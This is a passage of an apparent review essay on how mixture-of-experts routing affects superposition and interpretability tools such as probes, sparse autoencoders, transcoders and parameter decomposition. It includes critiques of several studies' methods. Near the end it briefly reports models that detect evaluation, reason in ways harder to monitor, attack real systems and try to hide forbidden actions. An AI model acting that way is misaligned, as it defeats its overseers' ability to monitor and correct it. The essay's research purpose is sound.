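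The second row assumes that the active neurons are known in advance. A router predicts which blocks of neurons will be useful, and the layer then computes every neuron in those blocks. Suppose all tokens with either feature go to one expert, which runs on a sixteenth of all tokens. Each neuron in this expert requires 125 million multiplications, so two dedicated neurons require 250 million, an eighth of what one shared neuron requires in the dense layer. But sharing one neuron inside the expert would still halve the number of multiplications, so routing doesn't remove the incentive to share.

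Routing also makes features less rare among the tokens each expert receives. If an expert runs on 1 in 16 tokens, including every token where a particular feature is active, a feature active on 1 percent of all tokens is active on 16 percent of that expert's tokens. In the two-feature autoencoder, where p is the probability that a feature is active, dropping a feature causes about 100 times as much error as sharing when p is 0.01, but only 5.5 times as much when p is 0.16. Sharing stops being worthwhile when p exceeds 4/7. For this feature, that would require an expert that runs on fewer than 1 in 57 tokens, and many features in language are far rarer than 1 percent. This implies that sparser routing will reduce superposition, but gives little reason to expect current models to be free of it.

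### Splitting a toy autoencoder into experts

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* reports a test with autoencoders that had to store 100 equally important features in 20 dimensions. One network kept its dimensions together, and the others divided them among experts:

| Experts | Dimensions per expert | Active experts | Active dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 20 | 1 | 20 |
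| 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The dense network represented the most features per dimension. Networks with more experts represented fewer, and the mixture-of-experts networks tended to stay near one feature per dimension. The dense network also had the lowest loss at every level of feature sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08, though the gap narrowed with more experts.

The paper attributes the reduction to sparser routing, but the three networks differed in their number of experts, with a quarter or a fifth of them active in each network. The comparison also doesn't directly test the argument about computation, because splitting the same 20 dimensions among experts gives features no extra room. The dense network used four or five times as many dimensions on each input, which may explain its lower loss. With the same amount of computation as the dense network, the network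 with four experts would have had 80 dimensions in total.

There may also be a problem with how the researchers scored the networks. They defined features per dimension as

(1/k) Σ pₑ‖Wᵉ‖²/m

where ‖Wᵉ‖² is the sum of the squared weights of expert e, and m is the number of dimensions per expert. The paper describes pₑ both as the probability that the router uses an expert and as the expert's average share of the output. The probabilities add up to k, but the shares add up to 1. If the researchers used the shares, the formula divides by k once too often, so the scores for 10 and 20 experts are a half and a fifth of what they should be. The comparison between the dense network and the one with four experts isn't affected, because k is 1 in both.

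Another experiment, more relevant to the argument about compute, used two or three features and kept the number of active dimensions equal to the dense network's, so adding experts increased the total number of dimensions. The dense networks switched abruptly between ignoring a feature, representing it in a shared dimension and giving it its own dimension, as in the earlier phase diagrams. With two or three experts, these abrupt transitions largely disappeared, and experts tended to have less superposition. The paper interprets the gradual transitions as a different strategy for representing features. Training noise could also explain them, since the paper reports that networks with experts trained less reliably, and inconsistent results would also make an abrupt transition look gradual.

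Experts didn't always represent features without superposition. The 1,000 experts examined came from networks with 100 features and ten experts of ten dimensions each, after ordinary random initialisation. About 46 percent had no feature free of superposition, and another 39 percent had only one.

The paper also describes a network that avoids superposition entirely by using a separate expert for each possible set of active features. With 100 features, of which up to five are active at once, this would take about 75 million experts. Far fewer would be enough if features occurred in predictable groups, such as those in German text or code. Routing whole blocks of neurons works poorly for features that combine freely.

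### Probing neurons inside experts

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) compared six dense language models with six mixture-of-experts models. It used the sparse probes that Gurnee and colleagues applied to Pythia, with each probe reading between 1 and 64 neurons. The 58 concepts included verbs, LaTeX fractions, loops in code and words in capitals. Each concept was tested on 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of it. Probes were scored by F1, which is 1 if a probe finds every example and makes no false detections.

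Probes on experts scored higher in almost every comparison. The difference was largest for single-neuron probes, which often did nearly as well on experts as probes that read many neurons. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing encourages models to represent concepts in dedicated neurons.

A larger total parameter count doesn't seem to explain this. OLMoE-1B-7B has about as many parameters as OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family, but uses only a seventh as many on each token. Single-neuron probes still scored higher on OLMoE. But OLMoE has about 1.05 million expert neurons across all its layers, while OLMo-7B has about 352,000 MLP neurons. The cost argument predicts that more neurons will help, so the comparison can't separate the effect of their number from the effect of routing.

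Herbst and colleagues also found that models with sparser routing had cleaner neurons. Mixtral-8x7B, with a routing sparsity of 0.25, scored above its dense counterparts but noticeably below Qwen3-30B-A3B, at about 0.06. These two models differ in many other ways, such as the size of their experts, which have 14,336 neurons each in Mixtral and 768 in Qwen3.

The researchers' method of choosing probes favours models with many experts. For dense models, they reported the best layer for each concept. For mixture-of-experts models, they trained a probe on every expert in every layer and reported the best one. They describe a training set and a test set but no separate data for this choice, so they apparently chose the best expert using the same tokens they used to score it. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so each test used fewer tokens and its score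 depended more on chance.

Suppose every probe in every model were equally good and classified 70 percent of tokens correctly on average. If the probes' random errors were independent, the best result for a concept would look roughly like this:

| Model | Routing sparsity | Probes to choose from | Average test tokens per probe | Best accuracy expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | dense | 32 | 1,250 | 73% |
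| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.25 | 256 | 312 | 77% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.125 | 1,024 | 156 | 82% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.06 | 6,144 | 78 | 88% |

The actual bias is probably smaller, since most experts should be poor at most concepts and are unlikely to rank first. But luck alone would make models with sparser routing look better, which is the trend Herbst and colleagues report.

Testing only routed tokens can also make a concept seem easier to detect than it is. The samples were balanced at first, but the router may send an expert mostly examples of the concept. If 90 percent of an expert's tokens are LaTeX, a probe that always predicts "LaTeX" gets an F1 of about 0.95 without using any neuron. On a balanced sample, the same probe would get about 0.67. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a coarse filter, but they don't mention rebalancing the samples after routing. They could check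 the chosen neuron on all tokens, counting its activation as zero whenever its expert doesn't run.

### The stream that all experts share

Even if each neuron inside the experts represented a single feature, superposition could still occur in the residual stream, which all the experts read from and write to. Features from different experts can overlap there, and routing may even increase the pressure toward superposition. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 4.7 million expert neurons across its 48 layers. Far fewer are active on any one token, but the stream still needs directions for whatever features the full set represents.

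Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, examined what MLP and expert layers write to the residual stream. They trained small language models with 19 layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream. A separate language model used one set of passages to describe what made each output coordinate large, then scored how well the description fitted another set. The researchers corrected this score for how well a description of a different coordinate fitted the same passages. A corrected score of 0 means that a coordinate's own description fits no better than another coordinate's, and 1 means that it fits perfectly.

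The average was 0.375 for a dense model and 0.268 for an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. Rotating the second model's outputs at random gave 0.289, so its original coordinates were no easier to interpret than arbitrary directions. Routing alone didn't produce readable coordinates in the residual stream, which isn't surprising because the stream has no privileged basis. These averages don't show how many features the stream holds, how much their directions overlap, or how routing affected the neurons inside the experts.

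### What a single expert does

If each expert handled one topic or task, researchers could interpret a model expert by expert. Herbst and colleagues argue that researchers can do this. They had a language model write a label for each expert in several layers of three models, based on the text snippets that produced the expert's largest outputs. Another language model then used the label to distinguish new examples for that expert from examples for other experts, usually with an F1 above 0.8. Many labels described narrow tasks, such as closing LaTeX brackets or completing chemical names.

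In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) reach a different conclusion. For each expert, they used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 latents that most affected whether the router chose it. They then sorted descriptions of the latents into about 50 groups by meaning. The latents of an expert with one coherent topic should all fall into one group, while random assignment would spread them across about 16.6. The average was 10.8 groups in a late layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b. The experts were therefore more coherent than random assignment would make them, but each one handled many unrelated features.

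The two results are compatible, because the labels came from each expert's strongest outputs. An expert may do one thing strongly and many others weakly, a pattern researchers had already seen in neurons of the SoLU models. Some labels failed for this kind of reason. One expert in OLMoE got a label about common abbreviations because "i.e." appeared in 11 of its 20 examples, although it also helped complete web addresses and words such as "jungle".

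Each expert in gpt-oss-20b has 2,880 neurons, so it could handle several unrelated features without superposition by giving each its own neurons. Lasy and colleagues still expect superposition inside experts because, as in the toy models, features that are seldom active together interfere less. Features from unrelated topics are seldom active together, so they can share an expert with less interference than closely related features would cause.

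They also suspect the load-balancing term, because a small batch of training text contains only a few topics, so spreading its tokens evenly sends tokens on one topic to many experts. This explanation seems less convincing for OLMoE, which trained on batches of 4 million tokens, enough for a thousand texts of 4,000 tokens each. But load balancing also discourages narrow experts by sending each expert more tokens than a few rare features could account for. If Qwen3-30B-A3B spread its tokens evenly, each expert would receive 62,500 out of every million. A feature that occurs once in 10,000 tokens would account for only 100 of those, so an expert would need 625 such features to fill its share, even if they never occurred together.

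Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, propose looking instead at the sequence of experts a token passes through. They recorded the top-scoring expert in each of nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b. With 32 experts per layer, there are about 35 trillion possible paths. Tokens that followed the same path often had related meanings, even in different languages. For example, "overseas" shared a path with its Chinese equivalents. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, colons in times such as 10:30 took different paths from colons that introduce lists.

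A path through the experts resembles a distributed code. Each expert responds to many things, but the combination is more specific, much as several polysemantic neurons together identified "social security" in Pythia. Researchers who interpret experts one at a time would face the same difficulty as those who interpret single neurons in a dense layer.

To test where this structure comes from, Ye and colleagues split the residual stream into the part that the router can read and the part that it can't, then grouped tokens by each part across the nine layers. An automated check judged at least 95 percent of both kinds of group interpretable, so interpretability doesn't distinguish paths from other ways of grouping tokens. But ten tokens sampled from a group included an average of 4.3 different tokens when grouped by the part the router reads, and only 1.1 when grouped by the other part. The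 router therefore seems to respond to something more abstract than word identity, while the rest of the stream carries that identity along with the token's language and position.

### Monet and its 262,144 experts

Some researchers have designed experts to be interpretable instead of trying to interpret ordinary ones. In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) wanted enough experts for each to represent a single concept. Storing hundreds of thousands of separate experts per layer would take too much memory, so they built each expert from two interchangeable halves.

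In the simpler version, each layer has 512 bottom halves, which read the input, and 512 top halves, which write the output. Combining bottom half i with top half j gives the expert

Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼσ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ

where U and V are weight matrices, b and c are biases, and σ is the activation function. This makes 512 × 512, or 262,144, possible experts. One part of the router chooses bottom halves and another chooses top halves. In the other version, an expert consists of a left half and a right half, each of which contributes half of its neurons.

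These experts are far from independent, since each half belongs to 512 of them. A LessWrong post about the design, also titled *Monet*, notes that the halves together are about as large as an ordinary MLP. In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, each half of the simpler version has 16 neurons, so a layer has 8,192 neurons. The 262,144 experts are combinations of fewer parts, just as the binary code for coloured shapes had more patterns than neurons.

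Monet also lacks the computational savings that make other mixture-of-experts models attractive. As the post explains, its efficient implementation computes all the halves for every token and then multiplies most of the results by zero.

Park and colleagues compared Monet with dense models based on the LLaMA architecture. All of them trained on 100 billion tokens, and Monet had slightly more parameters. These are average scores on eight benchmarks, without examples in the prompt:

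| Size of dense model | Dense | Monet, left and right halves | Monet, bottom and top halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million | 46.3% | 45.3% | 44.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 48.4% | 47.8% | 46.3% |
| 3.8 billion | 52.0% | 51.1% | 50.3% |

The better version lost about one percentage point. With five examples in the prompt, it lost between 0.7 and 1.7 points.

Some experts look very specific. One responds to "Bay" in place names such as "Bay Area", and another to the same letters in "Bayesian". But Park and colleagues don't report what share of experts has such a clear meaning, so these may be some of the best examples.

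Deleting experts from Monet provides broader evidence. In a version trained on code, the researchers deleted the experts that the router used mainly for one programming language. Deleting the Python experts lowered the chance of solving a Python problem within 100 attempts by 30.6 percentage points, but lowered the average for five other languages by only 1.1. In a text model, deleting the 4.1 percent of experts most associated with toxic text reduced the probability of a toxic continuation after a toxic prompt from 0.93 to 0.77, with no change in average benchmark performance. These results show that Monet keeps some kinds of knowledge fairly separate, but not that each expert has one meaning, because a group of experts can be specific to Python even if each of them handles many features of Python.

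### MoE-X and the chess test

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) introduced MoE-X, which stays closer to ordinary mixture-of-experts models. It has eight experts per layer and runs two of them. The experts use ReLU, and the router favours experts that will have few active neurons on the current token.

Counting active neurons would require running every expert, so the router estimates the number. It treats the weights in an expert as random draws from normal distributions. For a given input, the inputs to the expert's D neurons then also follow a normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the expected number of active neurons is

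DΦ(μ/s)

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below the given value. The router needs only summary statistics of the weights to compute this. Its scores correlated strongly with the actual number of active neurons, with a correlation stronger than −0.95.

The researchers tested the design on models that predict moves in written records of chess games. Chess is useful because the board position provides known features to look for. The coverage score measures how well the best single neuron detects each property of the board, and the reconstruction score measures how well the board can be recovered from the neurons together.

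| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| The same with ReLU | not reported | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |
| Monet, bottom and top halves | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, left and right halves | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |

Ordinary routing accounted for almost all of the gain in coverage, and ReLU accounted for most of the further gain in reconstruction. The special router added little. Switching from GELU to ReLU reduced the average number of nonzero activations from about 4,091 to 166.

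As in the probing study, having more neurons may explain much of the advantage. The dense and mixture-of-experts models each computed 4,096 neurons per token, but the models with eight experts had 16,384 in total. Coverage uses the best neuron for each property, so a larger pool helps even if its neurons are no cleaner on average. Yang and colleagues also found that widening a dense model's MLP layers, without routing, raised coverage, at some widths above that of a narrower model with a sparse autoencoder. Routing greatly reduces the compute that extra width requires.

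Both versions of Monet scored below the dense model. Yang and colleagues suspect that experts built from shared halves can't specialise independently. Another possible reason is that their test examined single neurons, whereas each Monet expert combines two halves. A neuron in a shared half could respond to several board properties even if each complete expert had a clear meaning.

MoE-X lost little performance on ordinary text compared with other mixture-of-experts models. Its smaller version had a perplexity of 19.4 on OpenWebText, compared with 18.4 for the ordinary mixture-of-experts model (lower is better). The larger version did better than the ordinary one, at 14.8 compared with 15.4, but results on the other benchmarks were mixed. Both designs had lower perplexity than dense models, though they used about 1.5 times as many parameters per token. A language model's descriptions of individual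 neurons in the smaller MoE-X predicted activations about as well as descriptions of sparse autoencoder latents for GPT-2 did. The larger MoE-X scored higher than the latents, but it was also larger than the GPT-2 model they came from.

### Sparse weights inside sparse experts

Routing lets a model have more neurons with little extra compute, but the neurons in each expert are usually still densely connected. A weight-sparse mixture of experts would skip whole experts and also fix most of the weights inside each expert at zero.

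Routing could greatly reduce computation, but probably not by enough on its own. Gao and colleagues estimated that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models. If routing ran a sixteenth of the experts and reduced computation by the same factor without harming performance, they would need about 6 to 60 times as much. This is optimistic, since routing doesn't reduce computation in attention layers and running fewer experts usually affects performance.

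Mixture of Wide Experts, a design by Mankash and colleagues, is a partial version of this idea, with zeros in a regular pattern that hardware can skip. Each layer has 768 experts with eight neurons each, and the router selects 38 of them. Every expert reads the whole residual stream but writes to only one of its 768 coordinates. This is equivalent to an ordinary mixture of experts with dense input weights and 767 of every 768 output weights fixed at zero.

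| Model | Loss on held-out text | Readability of output coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.452 | 0.375 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 2.220 | 0.268 |
| Mixture of Wide Experts | 2.417 | 0.523 |

The new design's readability score was similar to the 0.489 that sparse autoencoder latents achieved on the dense model. After random rotation, the score fell to 0.384, so in this model the original coordinates were easier to interpret than other directions. The model ran at 97.7 percent of the dense model's speed.

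But the new design lost most of the performance benefit of routing. The ordinary mixture of experts reduced the loss by 0.232 compared with the dense model, and the new design reduced it by only 0.035, about 15 percent as much. The two routed models used nearly the same computation, so the restriction on where experts could write caused most of the difference. The restriction also removed about a quarter of the parameters, which may have contributed.

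The design prevents two experts in one layer from writing to the same coordinate, but it doesn't remove superposition from the stream. With 19 layers, 19 different experts can write to each coordinate, and each can represent a different feature. Mankash and colleagues labelled nearly all 14,592 combinations of layer and coordinate separately. If most of these labels describe different features, and later layers can still read those features, the stream holds many more features than it has dimensions (768). Attention layers can also spread a feature over many coordinates again.

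One of their case studies suggests that the labels leave out much of the computation. After "A right angle is 90", the model gave "degrees" a probability of 0.715. Four coordinates with labels about numbers and measurement formed a chain of influence leading to this answer. Setting all four to zero lowered the probability only to 0.670, although this was a much larger effect than removing random sets of coordinates from the same layers.

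### What commercial adoption changes

Unlike weight-sparse training, mixture-of-experts routing reduces computation, so companies have a reason to adopt it even if they don't care about interpretability. Ye and colleagues reported in April 2026 that the ten highest-ranked models with published architectures on Artificial Analysis, an independent testing site, all used this design. If sparser routing does make neurons cleaner, commercial competition may make future models somewhat easier to interpret.

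The extra restrictions in designs such as Monet and Mixture of Wide Experts give up part of what makes routing attractive. In the comparison by Mankash and colleagues, the ordinary mixture of experts had the lowest loss and the least readable output coordinates, so a developer who cared only about performance would choose it. Using ReLU in each expert, as MoE-X does, seems easier to justify, because it accounted for most of the difference in reconstruction in the chess test and the full MoE-X design remained competitive on text.

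Developers choose the number of experts to lower the loss, not to separate features. If language contains a long tail of rare features, a model can use the neurons in additional experts both to separate features it already represents and to represent features it had left out. Researchers could train models with the same residual stream width and the same number of active neurons per token but different numbers of experts. Counting the features that the same type of decoder can read from the experts and from the residual stream would show whether the additional neurons reduce superposition or let the model represent more features.

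## Which interpretability tools depend on superposition

Researchers designed some interpretability tools for networks that have more features than dimensions. If future systems had less superposition, or represented features as curves or over time, some of these tools would lose much of their purpose, while others would hardly change.

### Supervised probes

A supervised probe requires labelled examples of a named property, usually one that a linear readout can recover. The property doesn't need its own neuron, and the number of other features in the layer doesn't matter much.

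More superposition would harm a probe mainly if more features were active at once, because inactive features add no interference. Suppose a probe reads an on-off feature along its own direction in 1,000 dimensions, while k other features with random directions are active at strength 1. Their interference has a standard deviation of about √(k/1,000). For k = 50, this is 0.22, and a threshold of 0.5 gives the wrong answer about 1 percent of the time. For k = 200, it is 0.45, and the error rate is about 13 percent.

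Curved features are a small obstacle for linear probes. Some language models represent days of the week and months of the year as points on a circle in a two-dimensional subspace, and two linear probes, one for each coordinate, could recover the position. In recurrent networks trained on a delay task, a feature's direction can change with its age, the number of steps since the input appeared, so the feature might need a separate probe for each age.

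The main weaknesses of probes have little to do with superposition. A probe can't reveal a property that nobody thought to label, and it can score well on one that the network never learned. Shi and colleagues review a study of chess models in which probes scored 0.89 at detecting castling rights in a randomly initialised network, because these rights correlate with the move number and the format of the game record.

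### What sparse autoencoders assume

Templeton and colleagues based their sparse autoencoders on the linear representation hypothesis and the assumption that models use superposition. The method also assumes that each feature needs only one dimension, that few are active at once, and that the activations at one layer are enough to identify them.

Without superposition, a dictionary wouldn't need more latents than the layer has dimensions, though a small sparse autoencoder might still help to find orthogonal features that don't line up with neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out in the Transformer Circuits Thread that, without superposition, researchers could find one feature direction, remove it from the activations, and search for the next in what remains. If directions overlap, as they do in superposition, removing one also removes part of the others.

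With more superposition, an autoencoder can reproduce activations fairly well and still miss the features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this in a study separate from their work on sparse transformers, using 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and autoencoders with 3,200 latents. Shi and colleagues report that two common designs explained about 67 percent of the variance in this test, but only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a close match among the latents. Another design, TopK, found 99.9 percent of the directions. When some features were much more frequent than others, as is probably true of real data, no design found more than 43 percent.

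Larger dictionaries may not solve the problem. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of the variance with the formula

0.186 + 2.708/N^0.317

where N is the number of latents. This gives 31 percent for 16,000 latents and 22 percent for a million, and it never falls below 18.6 percent. The floor is an extrapolation and says nothing certain about other methods. Part of the remainder could come from structure that sparse, one-dimensional latents fit badly. A curve, for example, may need many latents, each covering a short stretch of it. A feature that changes direction with age would probably need several as well.

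### How sparse autoencoders perform

*AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on 500 concepts. Probes were better at detecting the concepts, and autoencoders weren't competitive with methods such as prompting and fine-tuning at steering the model's output. For one of the steering scores, a language model rated how clearly a text included the concept, from 0 to 2.

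The steering result is in dispute because *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The detection result has more support. Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes that read autoencoder latents when training data were scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or different from the test data. In each case, ordinary logistic regression on the activations did better on average.

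Both studies of detection used concepts that researchers had already named, which favours probes. In chess models, the best autoencoders scored only 0.48 for coverage of the board's properties, while linear probes scored 0.98. Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised chess model scored 0.11, so the best autoencoders had recovered something that the trained model had learned.

On language models, it is harder to tell what the scores measure. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on real activations while freezing some of their weights at random values or keeping the latents' directions close to their random starting points. Shi and colleagues summarise the results:

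| Test | Frozen or constrained | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a latent's activity from a written description | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's behaviour through latents | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The restricted autoencoders weren't entirely random, since they still learned biases, thresholds and some of their weights. But a high score on these tests is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own feature directions. Makelov and colleagues used a more demanding test, trying to reproduce the effect of changing names in a sentence by editing only a few latents in GPT-2. An autoencoder with frozen random directions did markedly worse than trained ones.

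Sparse autoencoders are more useful for discovering unexpected concepts than for monitoring known ones. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception, power-seeking and security flaws in code without labelling any examples in advance. They warn that such latents don't show that a model is deceptive, because a model can represent lying without lying itself. Once researchers have found a concept this way, they can collect examples of it and train a probe to detect it.

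### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A transcoder imitates the computation of an MLP layer with a wider layer whose latents are rarely active. Suppose latent i in an early layer has activation zᵢ and writes along direction dᵢ, and latent j in a later layer reads along direction uⱼ. The direct contribution of i to j's input is then

zᵢ(dᵢ · uⱼ)

Only zᵢ depends on the text, so researchers can calculate the rest from the weights. An attribution graph links many such contributions into paths from the input tokens to the model's prediction.

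These graphs are useful only if the transcoders imitate the layers well. Whatever they miss goes into "error nodes", which have no interpretation. In an 18-layer model, 63 percent of the influence in the graphs passed through error nodes when each transcoder wrote to a single layer, and 39 percent when transcoders could write to several. The method also holds the attention patterns fixed, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to one token instead of another.

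For Claude 3.5 Haiku, attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Shi and colleagues note that this was the researchers' own judgement, which they found hard to quantify. Graphs can also be too detailed. In an addition example, each sum had its own latent, so the graph resembled a lookup table, though the calculation may have a simpler description.

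If neurons and residual channels each had one meaning, researchers could trace connections between them directly, as they do in weight-sparse models, and a transcoder would only add errors. More superposition would require wider transcoders and probably leave more influence in the error nodes. Recurrent networks are also difficult to trace because their gates multiply the state instead of just adding to it. Researchers could hold the gates fixed, as they now do with attention, but the graph would then leave out what determines which information the network keeps.

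### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any one input. Under superposition, connections between overlapping feature directions mix real connections with interference. Parameter decomposition has an advantage here because it doesn't start from those connections. In toy networks, it recovered mechanisms that used features in superposition and others that spanned several layers.

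The largest test that Shi and colleagues describe used a four-layer language model with about 67 million parameters. They used adversarial ablation to split 28 million of its weights into 38,912 components. Between 6,500 and 7,000 components remained in use, and this number hardly changed when the researchers allowed half as many components or up to four times as many. The number of active transcoder latents, by contrast, grew with the size of the dictionary. The stable count is some evidence that the components reflect the model more than the researchers' settings.

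The decomposition wasn't fully faithful. After 320 steps of searching, the researchers found ablations that drastically changed the output, even though the method had marked all the ablated components as unimportant. Nobody has tested whether the method separates real connections from known interference.

Parameter decomposition could remain useful without superposition, since a mechanism can involve many weights even if each neuron has one meaning. It may also suit features that change over time, though this is untested. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so one component might describe a mechanism that acts on a feature whatever the feature's age, whereas an activation dictionary might need several latents for the same feature. The method assumes that mechanisms add up in the weights, which may be false in any architecture.

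### Reading a model without a dictionary

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had underestimated how readable ordinary neurons are. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Cammarata's preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B, which count a neuron's positive and negative sides separately. About 90 percent of these sides had one main function, 7 percent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Mixture-of-experts models gave similar results.

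Cammarata also reinterpreted the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats and cars. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, which suggests it detects pointed shapes. This weakens one of the best-known examples of a neuron that mixes unrelated features.

The improvement over earlier studies is hard to measure because the standards differ. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70 percent of a sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, compared with 1.7 percent of all its neurons in 2023. But a neuron can have one main meaning even if a short description explains less than half of the variation in its activity.

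Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, superposition could remain in the residual stream, as it could in mixture-of-experts models with clean neurons. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, also thinks Cammarata's standard for a single meaning is too loose. He worries that neurons could together have important effects that their separate meanings don't reveal.

Anthropic's Jacobian lens also avoids learning a dictionary. For each token in the vocabulary, it calculates which direction in a layer would most increase the chance of producing that token now or later, averaged over many texts. In one test described by Shi and colleagues, the 16 best lens directions captured only 6 to 7 percent of the variance in a typical concept's direction. Swapping that part for another concept's put the other concept among the model's top five outputs in 59 percent of trials, compared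 with 5 percent when the rest was swapped. A sparse autoencoder that minimises reconstruction error could therefore use most of its latents for parts of the activations that matter little for the output.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards groups of activations with poor readouts. It still uses one linear map per layer, so it requires no assumption about how many features the layer holds. Its main limits are that it approximates the later layers as linear and describes concepts through words the model might produce.

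### Competing research strategies

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues described three strategies: train models without superposition, find the features of ordinary models after training, or reduce superposition somewhat during training so that the features are easier to find. They hoped that a complete list of features would help rule out deception. The list would probably include features for deception, since a model that understands people has to represent it, so the useful claim would be that these features play no part in certain circuits.

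They also argued that a model without superposition would be a valuable research tool even if it performed poorly, because researchers could use its known features as a reference for studying ordinary models. Gao and colleagues similarly plan to use small weight-sparse models to learn what to look for in frontier models. OpenAI also proposes extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models, because dense models are more efficient to run.

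Other large teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems whose solution would directly help make AI safe. In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited as an influential example Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being evaluated.

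Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is the need to investigate incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions.

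These newer aims depend less on solving superposition. A developer can use a probe to monitor a known kind of misbehaviour without identifying the model's other features. An investigator can look for the internal states that led to a particular incident. But neither approach can show that a model has no other dangerous behaviour, which was the purpose of the complete list. Cammarata disagrees with the pragmatic teams and argues that explaining the whole network may be easier than isolating a vague concept such as deception, because understanding each neuron makes its neighbours easier to explain.

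### Whether developers would choose readable models

A readable architecture offers no protection if the developers of dangerous systems choose one that takes less computation to train. Weight-sparse training takes far too much computation for frontier models, but even a much smaller increase could matter. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay substantial because only a few months often separate the leading US companies. An architecture that needs twice as much computation on the same hardware would add three months to a training run that normally takes three.

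Mixture-of-experts models avoid this problem, but developers who adopt them for their performance may not preserve any gain in readability. If recurrent models or reasoning in hidden vectors were cheaper, developers would have the same incentive to adopt them, even if they were harder to monitor. Designs that perform slightly worse, such as Monet, might appeal to a developer who already values interpretability.

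Tools for finished models let developers keep their preferred architecture, but some take a lot of computation to train. Shi and colleagues note that training the more than 400 autoencoders in Gemma Scope, an open collection for the Gemma 2 models, took over 20 percent as much computation as training GPT-3. Training a single probe takes very little in comparison. Neither tool makes the model itself slower or less capable.

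Company policy and law could also discourage designs that are efficient but hard to monitor. Mathur reports that Anthropic assesses the safety and monitorability of significant algorithmic advances before using them in training. Amodei has proposed a law that would require companies to assess monitoring risks before they train new frontier models or use them internally, and would let regulators block models with unacceptable risks. All the companies covered by such a law would share any disadvantage of readable designs, but competitors elsewhere would not. Amodei estimates that US models are generally six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a US requirement that delayed developers by longer than that could let companies that don't have to follow it take the lead.
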